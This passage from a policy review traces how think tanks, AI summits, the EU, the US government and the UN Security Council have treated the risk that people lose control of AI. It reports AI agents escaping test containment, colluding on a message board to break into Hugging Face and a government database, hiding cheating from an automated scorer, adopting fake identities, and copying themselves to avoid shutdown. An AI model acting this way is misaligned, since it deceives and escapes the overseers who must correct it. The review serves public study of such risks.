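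Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, reach similar conclusions in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against enemies that use AI, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. They advise against staking everything on winning the race to AGI, and also against trying to slow it.

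In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks that strategists have paid too much attention to the extremes of extinction and abundance. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way small faults will combine. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging accidents to become common.

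He argues that a country which manages these accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose the leader gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents and attacks. A rival starts two years later and gains as much but loses only $20 billion. The rival's total net gain matches the leader's eight years after the leader started, and is higher from then on. This gives governments a selfish reason to invest in safety. But the calculation works only if countries can recover from every accident, so it largely doesn't apply to existential risk.

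Shared danger could also make cooperation more attractive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game between states that includes risks that build up for all of them, such as misuse and misalignment. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading. As an illustration, suppose two states have an even chance of winning a race, and winning is worth 100 while losing is worth nothing. Racing is then worth 50 on average, and a state would reject an agreement worth 40. If racing also carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, its value falls to 35 and the agreement becomes the better choice. The states would still have to believe the 30 per cent estimate, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

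Researchers have also begun to work on the response and recovery plans missing from the 2024 assessment. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) weighs the feasibility of last-resort measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and the harm those measures would do. Vermeer had earlier concluded that it would be very difficult for AI to cause human extinction. A government can reasonably plan for such an emergency even if it thinks extinction very unlikely, just as it insures against unlikely fires.

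### Capabilities, actors and pathways

These analysts disagree about a great deal, but nearly all of them start from what an AI could do, who might use it and how the damage would occur, and spend much less time on what goals it would have. Vermeer and his colleagues assumed an AI whose objective was human extinction and asked what it could achieve. The case for MAIM holds whether or not a superintelligence obeys its owners. The accidents Jackson describes don't require a hostile machine. RAND researchers wrote much of this work, and several contributed to more than one study, so the shared approach may partly reflect the habits of one institution.

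RAND's focus on AI's capabilities has practical advantages. An official can check whether AI systems control chemical plants or could run without human help, but nobody can yet reliably inspect an AI's goals. Even the Existential Risk Observatory praised this focus, since an AI powerful enough to take control would be dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its own goals were.

It also leaves out much of what Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends heavily on whether training will produce systems that seek power on a catastrophic scale, and a study that assumes the motive cannot help answer that question. A finding that extinction would be very hard to cause is compatible with either view of how often an AI would try.

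Starting from the actor has its own difficulties when the actor may be a machine. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought the United States lacked the means to deal with a rogue AI. The agents had spread through so many systems that an effective response might be nearly impossible, and the participants wanted the government to have a detailed plan before such a crisis.

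## How have national governments and the AI summits treated the claim?

Governments' statements about existential risk from AI have been a poor guide to their actions. Officials talked most openly about extinction in the autumn of 2023, and by February 2025 the joint statement from an AI summit no longer mentioned catastrophe. Yet over the same period Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models, the European Union (EU) wrote loss of control into its guidance on a binding law, and members of Congress began drafting bills that would let officials block a dangerous model.

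### The speeches and the declaration of 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it the following month as he prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

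Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their claims unsubstantiated. They see von der Leyen's speech as a sign that this way of thinking already shapes policy. They also point to Yoshua Bengio's later role in writing the EU's code of practice and to a Californian bill on catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed. These examples are good evidence that the claim had reached people in power, but only Bengio's appointment is connected to a rule now in use. Bareis and colleagues also write that ties between technology investors and J. D. Vance, the US vice president, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but this is hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris in 2025.

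The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and all 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, agreed to its declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The text contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", but it recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes part of the risk to misalignment and loss of control, which it describes as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

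The declaration did not define "catastrophic", so a government that feared the end of humanity and one that feared a very large cyberattack could both sign it. It also covered bias, privacy and disinformation, and its signatories promised to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate". Although it committed no one to a particular rule, the declaration was still a diplomatic achievement because the United States and China both accepted a text that included the control problem.

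The summit's more lasting results were institutional. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, they included a Bengio-led report on the state of the science, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*, and a British institute for testing AI.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a different argument in London on the day the summit opened. She acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence, then asked about people AI had already harmed. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She also cited a woman threatened with faked explicit photographs and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

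Harris used "existential" in a different sense, to mean a threat to one person's life as they know it. Her examples are not evidence about whether AI could permanently end humanity's prospects, and she did not deny that it could. They are relevant to which harms governments should prioritize, and she wanted governments to address the full range. In the same speech she announced an American AI safety institute.

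### From Seoul to New Delhi

Three more summits followed. None of their texts is legally binding, and the wording about control became sharper once and then disappeared.

| Summit | What the main text includes on loss of control | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | No country represented |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI that can evade human oversight, or tends to | China attended but did not sign |
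| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | No leading AI power |

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU produced the most specific text in Seoul. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. This is close to the behaviour Carlsmith's argument predicts, and the ministers described it specifically enough for a tester to look for it. They also planned to work out, in time for the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

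Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made separate promises at Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the closest any summit came to a rule for stopping. But each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking its promise.

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened its agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to the technology. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It included a reference to the earlier summits' work on safety but set no thresholds and did not mention losing control. Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign.

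Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. The list of signatories is therefore a bad measure of who takes the danger seriously. The text China signed did not address loss of control, and Britain had done more than any other state to put that subject on the agenda.

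Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk at the Paris summit because it considered resources limited and other harms more urgent. That judgement depended partly on its view that generally intelligent AI was far off, a view that has held up poorly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the same shift in international meetings, from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as new capabilities were drawing attention back to the risks.

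At the India summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments. The United States signed this time, as did Britain and China, although the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. Because signing committed countries to so little, the longer list of signatories is weak evidence that they agree about the danger.

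Loss of control did come up in New Delhi, though outside the declaration. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a panel on 20 February at which Bengio named autonomous agents as the most important change of the past year. He said such agents work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people oversee them less. He was also concerned about how agents behave when they interact with one another. Five months later, OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to organise their break-in at Hugging Face.

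Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, used aviation to explain why a country that builds no frontier models should care about them. Singapore makes no aircraft either, but it could not run a major airport without taking an interest in how others build and maintain them. She also warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a false promise of protection, a criticism that also applies to a declaration with no rules.

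### The testing institutes and their new names

*Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the British institute's three initial tasks: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments and organisations. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. Neither government gave its institute the power to stop a model's release. The institutes could tell ministers what a model could do, which mattered because officials had until then depended mostly on what the companies told them.

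In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute added a team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. These excluded subjects were closer to the present harms that Harris had described, though many people took the change as a retreat from existential risk. The institute went on studying loss of control. In 2025 it published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves across computers and launched a fund for alignment research.

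Digital Watch reports that in the New Delhi discussion the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, described its testing before and after release and its free software for other evaluators. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a report by the institute in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". Whatever the institute is called, deceptive behaviour of this kind bears directly on whether people can control AI.

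The United States went further in June 2025, when it turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, but the government told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control. This focus is a sensible way to avoid chasing speculation, but it works badly for loss of control, which could be fully demonstrated only if it happened. The events of July 2026 did, however, provide a partial demonstration.

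### Loss of control in European law

The EU has done the most to turn the claim into a legal duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, repeats almost word for word the phrase about unintended issues of control from Bletchley's non-binding declaration. That vague phrase thus helped define what the law is about.

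The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Every signatory with a model classed as posing systemic risk must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources.

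This definition is easier to meet than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, and it includes no claim about extinction. A European official can ask a company for its loss-of-control tests without having an opinion on whether AI will destroy humanity.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

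The weak point is that each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, then promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. This resembles the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator can now examine and challenge the company's reasoning. How much protection that gives will depend on whether the Commission has enough expert staff to argue with the companies and is willing to delay a popular product.

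### Washington's change of practice in 2026

The US government has no comparable law, but its conduct changed quickly in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that in June the president signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

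The government has also used compulsion. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who signed the 2023 extinction statement, says the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system for new models. Because the administration had not published the framework behind it, outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to the American systems it most needs to test.

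Officials can use an unpublished framework to stop a dangerous model as effectively as they could with a law, as long as they want to. But outsiders cannot check whether loss of control is among the grounds for refusing a release, and later officials can change those grounds without telling anyone. The best-documented motive is fear of hacking, so an administration can act forcefully against dangerous models without accepting the argument that AI could end humanity.

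The official language has become harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the new term is now preferred in federal documents, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary software. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill that uses the word in its older sense. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry.

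Six AI companies also signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Vance presented it as proof that working with companies is better than regulating them. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In less than two years, the administration went from mocking talk of safety to setting deadlines for safety audits, but it still has not asked Congress for a law to enforce them.

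### Three bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want such a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Their prospects are uncertain, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

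The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user as one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. It sets the same threshold of harm as California's SB 53. The bill also counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, while California's law counts it only if it causes death or injury.

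But the July bill does not define loss of control, so a company could defend either the loose sense used in California's lawsuit against OpenAI or the much stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Its standard for acceptable risk is also awkward for existential threats, because the decision would depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A model's expected benefits must outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits, and a regulator values each life at $10 million. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss rises to $80 trillion and the model fails.

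The bill excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It would therefore do little about one route to permanent disempowerment, in which a government lawfully uses AI to entrench itself.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the original bill. Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

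Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the administration's informal licensing a legal basis. Schiff is plainly concerned about loss of control. In September he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind", and that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The bill's main remedy is more general. A licence can stop a dangerous model from reaching customers, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

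The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, including break-ins like the one in July. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

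The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. The year before, the administration had steered CAISI towards "demonstrable" risks. Hashim and colleagues conclude that under the draft, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is the only one of the three bills that addresses I. J. Good's old worry about machines that design better machines. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, although it has just one Republican supporter, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

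The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The commerce secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but the evaluators and safety standards would come later.

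## What has the United Nations done with the claim?

The United Nations (UN) has let scientists and company leaders present the case that advanced AI threatens humanity to the Security Council, and it has set up a scientific panel to study the technology. It has not restricted what any government or company may build. The Security Council has 15 members and can impose obligations on every state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, but most resolutions are only recommendations.

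### The Council's meetings from 2023 to 2025

Britain called the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Two outside experts spoke at the first meeting. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, passed on a warning from AI's creators that catastrophic and existential risks might lie ahead.

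The next meetings were mostly about dangers other than existential risk. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal session for Council members on hate speech and disinformation. A year later Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired the second formal meeting. In VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, he warns that AI lets hackers make their attacks more destructive and helps repressive governments target journalists. Digital Watch lists cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and inequality among the risks speakers named.

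The choice of experts probably affected what members heard. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British ambassador James Kariuki thanks Professors LeCun and Li for briefing the Council in 2024. Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he has long dismissed their fear of an AI takeover. The Council's presidency changes every month, and the country holding it has a large say in who speaks. A government that relied on these briefings could have heard in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, and in 2024 from a scientist who thinks that far-fetched, even if the evidence had not changed.

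South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. The unofficial automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows how differently the first speakers saw the problem. Guterres had four priorities: human control over the use of force, rules for AI, protection against disinformation, and help for countries that lack the technology. Bengio described three risks: concentration of power, malicious use and, last, loss of control. (The United Nations press summary lists loss of control first.) Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke about making AI smaller, cheaper and better at languages other than English.

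Bengio said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in perhaps five or ten years, and that scientists did not know how to make such systems follow instructions reliably. AI might then operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and put all of humanity at risk. He asked members to plan for this even if the probability was small. He also wanted more work on verification, or ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, because countries that distrust each other will need it.

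Guterres and Bengio both spoke of human control, but they meant different things. Guterres wanted a person to make every decision to use force, and he called for a treaty banning weapons that operate without human control. A weapon that picks its own targets would fail his standard even if its owners could switch it off at any moment. Bengio worried that people might be unable to correct or stop an AI system at all. That could happen with an unarmed system, such as an office assistant that copies itself to avoid being shut down. A delegate who calls for "meaningful human control" at the UN may mean either.

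Most member states were concerned with the first kind. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that Pakistan's minister said the UN Charter and international law should "fully govern" AI, and that he raised human control in connection with military uses. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes Guterres as warning of existential threats if people misuse AI, above all in war. Britain was a partial exception because it said in its statement that superintelligence was on the horizon. But the remedy in the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) was resilience, meaning learning to use AI and building it safely into society.

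| Formal meeting | Presidency | Outside speakers | How loss of control or extinction came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Yi Zeng, Jack Clark | Zeng warned of extinction |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | The main concerns were hacking, surveillance, weapons and inequality |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Bengio named it as one of three risks |
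| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | It was a main subject of the meeting |

On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomes it for recognising both AI's promise and the risks of using it irresponsibly. However, only four of the Council's 15 members signed it, and irresponsible use is a different problem from a system nobody can control. The Council returned to AI in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes as the latest in a series of debates, statements and warnings.

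### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency that September and called a meeting of ministers during the General Assembly's busiest week. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

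Bengio spoke first. In 2025 he had asked members to prepare for something that might be improbable, but a year later he told them that "the dangers are real and imminent". His own text of the speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, describes agents that escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said a human who did these things would be committing crimes.

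Most of this description is accurate, but ambassadors could easily have concluded more from it than the evidence supports. The agents were hiding their cheating mostly from an automated scorer, not from people. Bengio acknowledged the common suspicion that companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had validated the behaviour. They had, though METR's investigation was short and limited. The incident is strong evidence that companies can lose track of their agents, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is near.

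He also rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to go fast. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Any company can slow down on its own, but it may then lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is why Bengio wanted governments to act together. He asked them for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also wanted governments to license the most advanced systems as they license nuclear power.

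Licensing would reverse the burden of proof. At present an official who wants to stop a model generally has to find a reason, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator before starting it. National regulators license nuclear plants, and a government could likewise adopt Bengio's proposal at home without waiting for a world authority. But engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how frontier models might, so an AI regulator would have much less evidence for deciding what to approve.

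Altman, whose company had built the agents, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that people will be able to align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and dangers of frontier systems, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of vital infrastructure could share newly discovered weaknesses.

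The promise not to build without strong evidence would be very demanding if anyone enforced it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, so on his view the rule would currently forbid building it. A developer that judges its own evidence could decide that the evidence is strong enough because it wants to proceed. Altman seemed to recognise part of this problem when he said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments answerable to their people must help to shape them (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

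Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly. He named two dangers, misuse, especially for biological weapons, and a loss of control if AI improves faster than its developers' ability to control it. He also spoke of the benefits, and cited a molecular machine Anthropic had just announced that might one day help with gene therapy. He proposed three areas for international cooperation:

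- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier systems and verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing whether a model could escape control or help someone misuse it, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

The first item would be the easiest to agree on because it adds little. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons, whether or not they use AI. The convention has no system of inspection, so an agreement on AI would be worth much more if it included the second item. That item would also be the hardest to negotiate. Inspectors could in principle count the chips in a data centre, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy and hide.

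Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was the only one of the four whose company the agents had attacked, and he drew a different lesson. He warned against stories about AI that rely on fear, science-fiction imagery or treating machines as people, and said they should not drive decisions. In his view, the greatest risk is "asymmetry": attackers who have better AI than defenders, and a few companies or countries that have better AI than everyone else. He asked for open-source tools and a duty to share full records of what agents do.

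Those records would have helped after the July break-in, since outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of what they learned about it. Open-source models are a more difficult remedy. They spread power and let defenders study how AI works, but they also give attackers the same tools. No company can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Hugging Face's business is hosting shared models, so Delangue had a commercial interest in his advice, as Altman and Amodei had in theirs.

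The four speakers disagreed about how frightening the future is, but all of them wanted better reporting of incidents, which was the most practical idea of the day. Judging by a headline in *The News International*, Australia learned of the intrusion into its database only months later. But governments would have to agree on what to report, which is why Bengio put the definition first. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but probably none would count under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. A treaty that left the term undefined could therefore overwhelm officials with reports from one country while another sent none.

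Incident reporting also depends on people learning from failures, so it can prevent an existential catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind come first.

### How the governments answered

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, accepted the warning. He said that the companies' leaders had told the Council they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he promised to make control of AI central to the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. He hoped for a single set of global safety standards. Britain had told the Council about superintelligence in 2025 and offered resilience, so it was now asking something considerably different of other countries.

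France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, add that he wanted AI to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. Taken literally, that limit would slow frontier development a great deal. He also urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system of governance.

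France's case for involving the Council was more conventional than the comparison with HAL. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that can be used for harmful as well as peaceful ends. The Council has dealt with weapons based on such expertise for decades. An AI system that escapes its developer is a less obvious matter for a body concerned with threats from states and armed groups, because nobody may have intended any harm. The Australian case is a stronger argument for involving the Council than the one France made. An American company's agent had entered another government's database, and a similar intrusion could easily cause a dispute between less friendly states.

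The United States rejected new controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure, and that discussion among states "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. He had rejected international control of AI before the Council a year earlier, so the summer's incidents had not changed the American position on this point.

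In his reported remarks, he objected to the remedy but did not deny that people might lose control of AI. By then his own government was asking companies to submit frontier models for assessment and had used export law to shut two of them down. It would have had little reason to do either if it thought the danger was imaginary, though fear of hacking explains most of what it did.

Kratsios was also one of the few speakers to use the word "superintelligence", according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). President Trump had used it the day before to praise AI in general. Counting how often delegates said the word would therefore place the United States among the governments most concerned with superintelligence, even though it was the one most opposed to acting on it through the UN.

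China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more worried about who would own the technology. He warned against "digital hegemony" and against cliques that force other countries to take sides, and he called for open-source cooperation. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. The same article concludes that diplomats and executives mostly agreed on how great the danger was, but the speeches it reports don't support that conclusion. Fu's objection to hegemony, for example, would apply equally if AI could never escape human control.

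Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that the first step in reducing the risk was to ensure human control over what AI does. But he said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments, include everyone and proceed by consensus. National controls are enough for a danger that stays in one country, but they would be little help if another state let an unstoppable system escape. Requiring consensus would also let any one government block a common limit.

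The elected members of the Council, who serve for two years and have no veto, have more to gain from common rules because few of them could influence a frontier developer directly. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and the stability of states was plainly the Council's business. He wanted members to prepare a common defence without waiting for a collapse, and warned that today's hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". He also cautioned against regulating AI too heavily. His examples were cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so his speech is good evidence that Liberia wanted the Council to act early, but weaker evidence that Liberia had accepted the argument about machines with goals of their own.

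### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly's most important decision on AI was to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Guterres told the Council the following month that the two bodies would connect science with policy and let every country take part. The earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul had each included fewer than thirty countries.

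The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess existing research on AI's capabilities, potential benefits and risks, and report every year to the Global Dialogue. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian uses of AI, so they leave out autonomous weapons and nuclear command, which have taken up much of the Security Council's time.

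In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the panel because no country has a veto in the Assembly. But the country with the leading AI companies had opposed the UN's main source of scientific advice on AI before the panel had published anything.

The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the same month the panel issued its preliminary report. By September the panel had also published a brief on AI agents and the risks of misalignment. The brief described the attack on Hugging Face, so delegates arriving in New York could now read about the incident in a document from the UN's own scientists. A foreign ministry without AI specialists can rely on such a document more easily than on an account from a company or campaign group.

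The brief should make officials more confident that the incident happened as described, but it does not add a new investigation to those of OpenAI and METR. The same caution applies to Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*, helped write Europe's code of practice, and briefed the Security Council two years running. An ambassador who met the warning in all four places might think that four authorities had reached it independently. Bengio worked with many other experts on the reports and the code, so the findings are not his alone, but the sources overlap much more than their titles suggest.

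The panel's mandate allows it to describe how agents behave and how sure scientists are about the reasons, but not to recommend policy. Bengio was therefore giving his own opinion when he asked the Council to license frontier AI.

### Runaway AI in the General Assembly

A few days before the Assembly's 2026 session opened, Guterres named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. "Runaway" suggests AI that people can no longer stop, whereas in 2025 he had mostly warned the Council about people misusing AI, particularly in war.

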